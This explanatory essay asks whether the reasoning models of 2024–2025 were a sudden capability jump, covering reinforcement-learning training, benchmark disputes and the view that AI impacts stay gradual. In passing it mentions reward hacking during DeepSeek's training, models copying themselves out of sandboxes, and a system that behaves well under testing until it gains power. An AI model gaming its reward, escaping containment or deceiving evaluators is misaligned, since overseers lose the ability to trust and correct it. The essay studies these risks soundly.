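# Were the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 a sudden jump in AI capability?

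## Reasoning models and the assumption that AI advances without sudden jumps

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Other companies followed within months, and scores on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming rose steeply.

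The speed of progress matters because much AI safety planning assumes it will be gradual. If AI systems improve bit by bit, their failures should show up while the systems are still weak, and regulators, companies and professions should have time to learn from them. Some observers took the reasoning models as evidence that AI capability can jump suddenly. Others replied that test scores jumped while reliability, everyday use and effects on the world kept changing slowly. Judging between these views requires knowing what reasoning models do differently from earlier models and what "gradual" means.

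### How developers make a reasoning model

A reasoning model starts as a base language model, a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model can already solve some problems, and it solves more if it writes out intermediate steps. Researchers showed in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question often improved the answer. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. The new part was training the model to get better at working through problems in steps.

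OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes this training only in outline. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much fuller account for R1, a comparable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, which shows the mechanism most clearly because the company added no human-written examples of reasoning after the base model's initial training.

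Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial and reward, so something has to supply the reward. For chatbots, developers had mostly used a second model that imitates human preferences. But when a mathematics problem has one correct answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, a computer can check the result directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives these verifiable tasks as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning systems.

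Guo and colleagues show a half-trained model's attempt to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question. In one answer, it might square the equation twice, get x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, and add up the four roots. Their sum is zero, which is wrong because squaring introduced false roots. When a = 3, the roots are 1, −2, and roughly 2.3 and −1.3, but only x = 1 satisfies the original equation. In another answer, the model might test the roots, discard the false ones and get the correct result, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, which equals 1 when a = 3.

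A program compares each final answer with the known one. A correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. (A further reward covers layout only: the reasoning and the answer must sit in their proper places.) Nobody grades the steps in between. The algorithm then compares the 16 answers with one another and gives each a score, its advantage:

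advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all follow the layout. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, but limits how far each update can go. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, no answer differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

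In the printed attempt, the half-trained model squared both sides until it reached the quartic, broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the first line. Over the whole of training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the reward alone. That may be slightly overstated, because they also report that the base model's training text included plenty of mathematical reasoning and web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

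DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in several stages, adding example conversations and, for tasks such as writing, learned reward models. When DeepSeek trained against the reward model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

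Reasoning training produced larger gains on tasks where answers were easy to check. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary chat model, V3, on the same base. On AIME, a mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 scored 49.2%. Guo and colleagues attributed the small gain on SWE-bench to slow tests, which had kept them from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering. The comparison probably understates what reasoning training adds, because V3 had learned in part from the outputs of an earlier R1.

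### Spending more computation on an answer

After training ends, the model's parameters stay fixed. A user enters the equation, the model writes its chain of reasoning and then its answer, and no program checks the result. Inference compute, the computation the model uses while answering, can still vary.

A model can use more computation by writing a longer chain of reasoning. On competition problems from 2024, Guo and colleagues found that R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main non-reasoning model at the time, wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%.

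Another way is to produce many chains and choose among their answers. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with a single attempt, 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000. Voting does little for a model without o1's training. With 64 attempts, GPT-4o went from 9.3% to 13.4%. OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising smoothly with both training and inference compute, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation.

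### The main releases

- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1-preview.
- December 2024: OpenAI announces o3, with test scores that set off much of the dispute.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- February 2025: Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- March 2025: Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- April 2025: OpenAI releases o3, in a different version from the one it had announced.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.

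Reasoning is now standard in leading models, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on verifiable rewards the "dominant paradigm" for producing it.

### Three ways to measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, such as the AIME, which has 15 problems to an exam. Percentage scores can't go below 0 or above 100, so a model family that improves steadily can seem stuck near zero, then shoot up, then stall near 100. A reasoning model's score also depends on its inference budget. On the same AIME exam, o1 scored 74%, 83% or 93% depending on that budget. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic criticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.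 They give the example of GPT-4, whose high marks on the bar exam are little evidence of its ability to practise law.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results. Using many benchmarks lets the index distinguish between models even when they have reached the top score on one of them. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and the index doesn't measure anything its benchmarks leave out.

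A time horizon measures an AI model's capability in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of a model's chance of success against the time a person needs, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A 50% time horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself runs.

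### What "gradual" can mean

People who say that AI advances gradually may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not be evidence against the others.

Progress may be gradual over time, meaning that capability does not rise far more in one month or year than in the ones before. Most people probably mean this by gradual progress, and it is the version that a single release could most easily contradict.

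*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities make no large jumps relative to computation, research effort and data. It explicitly makes no assumption about progress relative to calendar time.

Progress may instead be gradual in its effects, with work, the economy and the harms from AI changing slowly however fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this because they think a sudden gain in AI methods affects the economy only when people build products with it and others adopt them.

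If a company used in three months the computation and research that earlier trends would have spread over three years, its next model would arrive well ahead of schedule. Progress would not be gradual in calendar time, but approximate continuity would still hold, because the model would be about as capable as the earlier trend predicts for that much computation and research. Its effects on the world need not jump either if hospitals, courts and firms take years to put it to use. Shah and colleagues discuss a more dramatic case, in which AI systems take over AI research. Capability might then jump in calendar time, but only because research effort had already jumped.

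Epoch AI estimated how much pre-training compute (the computation spent on a base model's initial training) GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using a curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute for OpenAI's earlier models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and model pairs, the central estimate was around ten times as much, within a range of one to a hundred. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the training compute. DeepSeek's reasoning training was also inexpensive. Guo and colleagues estimated that turning their base model into R1, including the R1-Zero run, cost $294,000 in rented computing time.

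Measured against training compute alone, capability did jump. It is harder to say whether approximate continuity failed, because training compute is only one of the inputs. Compute used at inference is another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model for which Epoch AI could separate the gain from training from the gain from longer reasoning at inference. Roughly half came from longer reasoning, which used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens. Research effort is also an input, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it went into o1. DeepMind's definition also refers to "general" capability. Most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined improved with reasoning, but benchmarks lean towards tasks with checkable answers, where this training works best, so they may overstate the general gain. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. On these numbers, o1 is some evidence against approximate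 continuity but doesn't clearly refute it.

### From gradual progress to gradual feedback

The practical interest of all this lies in an inference that safety planning often leaves implicit:

1. AI capability grows gradually.
2. So failures appear first in weak systems and low-stakes uses. (A capability jump threatens this step.)
3. So institutions see those failures and come to understand them.
4. So they change their rules and practice before the stakes rise.

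A jump makes the premise in step 1 false and leaves step 2 unsupported. If one version of a model cannot carry out a dangerous task at all and the next does it reliably, developers never get to study the failures of a version that does it badly. Shah and colleagues rely on continuity because it lets developers test their safety methods as capabilities grow and build defences slightly before they are needed. For example, developers can strengthen sandboxes (sealed computing environments) before models become able to copy themselves out.

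They allow for sudden gains that are not too large, too frequent or too general. They argue that the severe harms they worry about depend on complex plans, which need reliable performance, and that a spike in one narrow skill leaves other skills as bottlenecks. So a rise in test scores alone does not refute step 2. It also matters whether the new models were reliable and whether they improved outside mathematics and code.

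Step 4 has a separate weakness, because even if approximate continuity held perfectly, computation and research effort could grow so fast that a regulator had only weeks to react. Shah and colleagues accept this and expect that AI systems would have to do part of the safety work.

The inference could still hold after a jump in capability if the effects are gradual. If people put new models to work slowly, and in low-stakes settings first, then a very capable system still fails in small ways before it can fail in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had apparently not anticipated. They also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part and which led to new circuit breakers on trading. The argument depends, though, on harm arriving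 through wide deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe most of it will. It is much weaker for a harm that needs only one capable model and one determined user.

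## The case that o1 and o3 were a sudden jump

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December. People who think AI capability jumped that autumn usually begin with ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which OpenAI's language models had made almost no progress in four years.

### Four years near zero on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced the puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of small grids, an input and its output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output and apply it to a new input. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes a puzzle whose solution is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any rectangle the line crosses blue.

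Chollet explained the design in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. The puzzles need only what he calls core knowledge, which a small child has, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Each puzzle is new, so remembering solutions from the internet doesn't help. He said people who do small paid tasks online scored about 85%.

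Chollet thought language models failed because they work like a huge memory. In his view, a model responds to a prompt by fetching a stored pattern that fits and applying it. A larger model stores more patterns and can do more tasks, but Chollet calls this skill rather than intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to master an unfamiliar task quickly from little data, and he built ARC-AGI-1 to measure it.

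Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC Prize competition with Chollet, listed the scores of successive OpenAI models. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter article *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) reproduces his list. The two o3 scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Year | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2% |
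| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 21% |
| 2024 | o1, high setting | 32% |
| 2024 | o1 Pro | about 50% |
| 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |

ARC Prize ran the December model on 100 private puzzles, at two compute settings that OpenAI chose. The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation as the lower one. ARC Prize later called this model o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

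Chollet had been a prominent skeptic of language models, so his verdict carried weight. Writing for ARC Prize, he called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and argued that "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." His main evidence was the four years of flat scores. Developers had scaled up the GPT models about as far as they could, and the models still scored far below the 50% that simple brute-force search programs had reached years before.

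Chollet's explanation was that o3 could combine things it knew in new ways while it worked on a puzzle. He treated each chain of reasoning as a small program in ordinary language, and supposed that o3 searched through many such programs while a second model judged which looked promising. He called this speculation, and Lambert thought it was wrong. ARC Prize reported 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles at 1,024 attempts each, or about 55,000 tokens per attempt. A single model can write a chain that long without any search, and o3 could then have given the most common of its 1,024 answers. DeepSeek's R1, which followed a month later and needed no search, makes Lambert's account more likely.

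This disagreement affects which model marks the jump. If Lambert is right that o3 was the o1 method scaled up, the jump came with o1, and o3 gave a first sign of how fast the new method could improve. Lambert also suspected that o3 had a larger base model than o1. If so, some of the gain came from ordinary scaling, although the flat scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4o suggest that this was the smaller part.

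### Mathematics, programming and science

The jump in mathematics was already visible with o1. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per AIME problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74%. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 percentage points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. It also beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but the average rose only from 88.0% to 90.8% because GPT-4o's score was already high.

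o1 also impressed outside testers. *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the model "head and shoulders above every other LLM on the market" and reported having trouble inventing puzzles that o1 couldn't solve.

At first, the ARC-AGI-1 scores did not fit this account well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* asked why a model that did so well on AIME and on programming olympiad problems scored only modestly on the grid puzzles. One possible answer was that the new training helped with little besides mathematics and code. That answer became harder to defend three months later, when o3-preview scored 75.7% on the puzzles.

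OpenAI's December announcement also included a score on FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI had introduced six weeks earlier, on 7 November. It consists of several hundred original problems, and the harder ones take expert mathematicians hours or days. No model had scored above 2%, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. OpenAI also reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and a Codeforces rating of 2,727, which would place o3 at around 200th among human competitors.

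Lambert called o3 a "step change" and "far more unexpected than o1". He wrote that observers had long seen o1 coming, but that even people optimistic about reasoning methods would not have expected o3 to do so well on ARC-AGI-1.

### Why a jump would matter beyond the tests

DeepMind's paper on approximate continuity allows for a sudden gain in one narrow skill, since a model's other skills would still hold it back. Reasoning training doesn't fit that exception well, because one method raised scores in mathematics, programming, science and unfamiliar puzzles within months. Hacking, a skill with obvious potential for harm, also improved. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that o1 scored 23% on OpenAI's internal set of professional hacking exercises and the released o3 scored 58%. A defender who had studied o1's failures on those exercises would have had well under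 a year to use the lessons before a much better model arrived.

The breadth of the gains had limits. OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. Lambert himself left open whether better reasoning would be worth much on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

The source of the gains also made them hard to foresee. Late in 2024 many people were arguing about whether AI scaling had "hit a wall", because larger base models were improving less than their predecessors had. In a reply that Willison (2024) quoted three days after the o3 announcement, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark granted the point about larger models but held that progress had continued by other means, and that "if anything the curve has steepened". Measuring progress now also required counting the computation a model uses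 after training. Anyone who looked only at the size of training runs, as legislators did when they wrote training-compute thresholds into law, would sensibly have forecast a slowdown for late 2024, because reasoning training barely changed that size.

Some people did see the new method coming. In the June 2024 interview, Patel told Chollet that many believers in scaling already expected to add reinforcement learning, or extra computation at answering time, to large models, and thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet replied that it was no mere technical detail, saying "It is everything." The believers were right that the method would be fairly easy to add, and Chollet was right that models would do badly on his puzzles without it. Chollet also recalled in his o3 article that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had hinted at research in this direction in June 2023. The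 direction of progress was therefore public knowledge well before o1, but people did not foresee how soon the gains would come or how large they would be.

### Forecasts that the results overtook

If capability really jumped, people who had put forecasts on record should have been caught out. Several were, some more clearly than others.

Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year. Six months later, o3 scored slightly under 80% at its cheaper setting and well over 80% at its expensive one. Chollet had said in advance that a high score would mean little if the developer had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles, but that he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were new to it. In December he judged that o3 could adapt to new tasks, but denied that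 it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. A commenter under Zach Stein-Perlman's forum post *o3* (2024) pointed out that Chollet could have used his own condition to dismiss the result but had not. The commenter called the o3 score a "huge update", having previously thought, largely because of Chollet's arguments, that there was a real chance that AGI was impossible this century.

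The mathematician Terence Tao said that the hardest FrontierMath problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Commentators often quoted this after the o3 announcement, but it is weak evidence of a sudden jump because the benchmark also includes easier problems. According to a correction Stein-Perlman added to his post, about a quarter of the problems are at the level of undergraduate work or the International Mathematical Olympiad, half are at the level of graduate exams, and only the last quarter resemble early research. In principle, a model could score 25% without solving any problems of the kind Tao meant.

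A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, provides better evidence because o3 was announced while it was running. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the survey asked 421 people to forecast AI scores for the end of 2025. Binksmith and colleagues note that, among those who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the 24% that the organisers recorded for o3 in December 2024. The progress these respondents expected over a year had apparently arrived within weeks. The survey's participants were not generally sceptical of AI, since half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

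Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, entered her predictions on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement. When she later scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath. Her overestimates are some evidence against the view that reasoning models generally exceeded expectations.

The full survey results are similarly mixed. Across early and late respondents, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI gives the outcome as 40.7%. Respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 80.9%. On Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. People who follow AI closely were surprised by o3's mathematics but forecast the following year fairly well. That looks more like one abrupt step than a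 field that had become unpredictable.

### What later tests took back

Much of the December evidence has since weakened, starting with the ARC-AGI-1 scores. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and gave no further details. ARC Prize could not test a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. Training on those puzzles was legitimate, since the set exists for that purpose, but Chollet meant the benchmark to measure how well a solver performs without such preparation. The GPT scores in the table are also a poor comparison if only o3-preview was trained on the puzzles.

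The GPT models were also never the best ARC-AGI-1 solvers. By June 2024 a developer named Jack Cole had reached about 35% with a tiny language model that he trained on millions of generated puzzles and that adjusted itself to each test puzzle. By December an ensemble of low-budget entries to the ARC Prize competition had scored 81% on another private set, as Chollet mentioned in his o3 article. So 75.7% was a leap only for general-purpose models, not for puzzle-solving software in general, and o3-preview's special training makes it doubtful that it counts as a general-purpose model.

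Cost is another difficulty. ARC Prize now estimates that o3-preview cost about $26 per puzzle at the cheaper setting and $4,560 at the other, or $456,000 for the full set of 100. It had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The o3-preview figures are estimates because OpenAI never published a price for it, and ARC Prize has revised them more than once as OpenAI priced other models. A capability can be real even if it is expensive, and Chollet expected prices to fall quickly. But nobody could have used this one widely in December 2024, which matters if the worry is about effects on the world.

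The released o3 scored much lower. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports 41% at the low setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting the model failed to answer most of the puzzles, so ARC Prize published no official score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had built the released model for chat and other products, had not trained it directly on the puzzles and allowed it less computation per answer. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format that ARC Prize introduced in March 2025, the model's best official score was 2.9%, or 3.0% on ARC Prize's later leaderboard. Chollet had expected a score under 30%, and above 95% for a clever person without training.

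So o3 had not acquired a general ability to solve puzzles of this kind. Chollet wrote in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows a system has "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much. This claim was much more modest than the one in his December 2024 article, which described o3 as arguably close to human level on the puzzles.

The FrontierMath figure has also shrunk from the 25% OpenAI claimed. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. One possible reason Epoch AI gave for the gap is that OpenAI used an earlier version of the benchmark, with 180 problems instead of 290. An OpenAI employee also said the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

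There was already reason for suspicion in December, because OpenAI's chart showed two bars for o3. Stein-Perlman noted that day that the darker bar was at only about 7%. He took it to be the score for a single attempt, which would make it the fair comparison with the earlier 2%, and guessed that the 25% came from taking the most common of many answers. If he was right, o3 roughly tripled or quadrupled the previous best with one attempt, and most of the twelvefold increase in the headlines came from using more computation on each problem.

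Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the 300 core problems, and that Epoch AI should have told contributors and the public more clearly. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, and neither does the later result of about 10%, since Epoch AI was testing a different model with less computation. But an announcement this surprising would have been more convincing if it had relied on a test that OpenAI had not paid for and could not see.

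The December numbers look more premature than false. The best FrontierMath score was above 40% by the end of 2025, so the best models had passed o3's announced level within a year. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports on a contest at MIT in which eight teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists answered 23 FrontierMath questions. o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, scored higher than the average team but lower than the teams combined. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the top entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated in September 2026.

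The best remaining evidence for a jump comes from less spectacular results. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 without direct training on the puzzles, while GPT-4o had scored 5% a year earlier. o3's training data probably included some of the puzzles from the web, but so did earlier models' data, and ARC Prize judged that simply scaling up older models would not easily explain the improvement. The gain in competition mathematics is stronger evidence. It did not depend on o3-preview or on extreme spending, and DeepSeek, a different company using a published method, doubled its AIME score by adding reasoning training to the same base model.

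This leaves a smaller claim than the one people made in December 2024. No model could solve novel puzzles at a human level for a reasonable price, or reliably solve a quarter of FrontierMath in a single attempt. But within about a year, general-purpose models went from failing at two kinds of problem to solving at least half of them, mainly because of a change in training that wasn't visible in the size of training runs. Whether that was a sudden jump depends on how fast models were improving before. Epoch AI (2026) describes capabilities as accelerating with the help of reasoning models.

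## The case that impacts stay gradual even if capabilities jump

Even if the jump of late 2024 was real, Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect AI to change the world slowly, over decades. Their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls sudden improvements in AI methods "certainly possible" but denies that these turn directly into economic effects. Their position is called the normal-technology view, after the essay's title. "Normal" doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), objected that anything on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. But the word matters less than their prediction about timing and their reasons for thinking that a much better model would not bring much faster change.

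### Four stages from a new method to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as large language models. Innovation, in their usage, means building products with that method. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require new job structures, norms and laws. Narayanan gives an example from programming in his World Bank slides, which are also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and at the diffusion stage software becomes extremely personalised.

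They see limits on speed at every stage. Even invention is slowed by factors such as hardware shortages and AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because it depends on the limits at later stages.

Product development is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round. Booking travel is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still serious enough that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its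 own) can't easily learn the job by trial and error on real customers. DeepSeek could let its model get thousands of equations wrong because wrong answers did no harm and a program caught them.

Another obstacle is tacit knowledge. Much of what an organisation knows is in its employees' heads and habits, so a model can't learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers will have to repeat the learning loop in each sector, and for complex work perhaps in each organisation. Privacy worries and data rules limit how much of this knowledge firms will share with AI companies. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks developers could get round this simply by paying enough people to let themselves be recorded at work, then adding the recordings to the next training run. That might well capture much tacit knowledge, but someone would still have to do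 it for one kind of work after another, unless skills learned in one field carried over to the next.

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to score, so they miss these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build an application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. They say such studies usually find modest benefits, with AI helping people more often than replacing them.

The last two stages depend on people and organisations changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training,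 none of which a better motor could have done for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect even a highly general AI to automate much of the economy at once. When machines take over a task, they argue, it becomes cheap and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so what counts as valuable work keeps changing.

The argument is most convincing for cars, hospitals and factories. It is weaker for software, where programmers can often test a change first and undo it later, and where many people already have the product. A company can add a new reasoning model to an existing chatbot overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but insist that having access to a model doesn't mean using it. They note that nearly a year after thinking models reached ChatGPT, under 1% of users chose them on a given day. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will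 be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan acknowledged that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt, which suggests that the limits on the speed of diffusion are weakest in the field that builds AI.

### Why faulty systems should fail early

Narayanan and Kapoor make an economic claim, that better models won't remove the barriers to diffusion, and a safety claim, that people can keep control of AI systems without first guaranteeing that the systems share human aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that a reader can accept either claim without the other, so the economic argument doesn't show that AI is safe.

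On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system must perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. Their example adapts the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that seizes the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

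If organisations really behave this way, step 2 of the inference to gradual feedback survives a jump in capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. They also surveyed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, including assessments of criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical models that are decades old.

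Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is more awkward for their argument. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could use a clue that came from the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals and regulators are right to be slow, but hospitals were already using the tool when its failure came to light.

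The argument also assumes that behaviour in small jobs predicts behaviour in large ones. A system that recognised when people were testing it could behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one" and say developers can handle it through testing, monitoring and other AI tools. Sudden capability gains can cause problems even without deception. A firm that already trusts one version of a model with its accounts may give the next version the same access on its first day, relying on the old version's record even if the two differ greatly.

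Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, and they admit that social media went badly because its harms were hard to attribute and regulators acted slowly. They also accept that AI adoption could become too fast for regulators. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, but they named the adoption rate as a key number to watch.

### Could any new model count against the view?

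Interest in the normal-technology essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people on its release in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September guide that readers who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count a poor release as evidence for their view. They said that a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it either.

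This is consistent, but it means hardly any benchmark result, including o3's, could count against their view. They call their thesis a very weak claim and say many readers see it as "almost tautological." If no model release can refute the view, it has to be testable in some other way.

If AI took over consequential work in several industries within two or three years, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual impacts would be wrong, whatever the benchmarks showed. But the forecast covers decades, so a government that relied on it might discover an error too late. They also make two narrower predictions that people could check sooner. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They concede that both predictions need more precise wording.

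Narayanan and Kapoor also treat some evidence about capability as relevant. In the subtitle of their May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they denied that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. But by September they were planning to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would detect when agents crossed thresholds necessary, though not always sufficient, for transformative effects in a field. Crossing them, they wrote, would "much more acutely stress our theses". So their advice to ignore breakthroughs can't apply to every breakthrough, since an agent that can do a whole job would matter even if a higher score on a mathematics exam may mean little.

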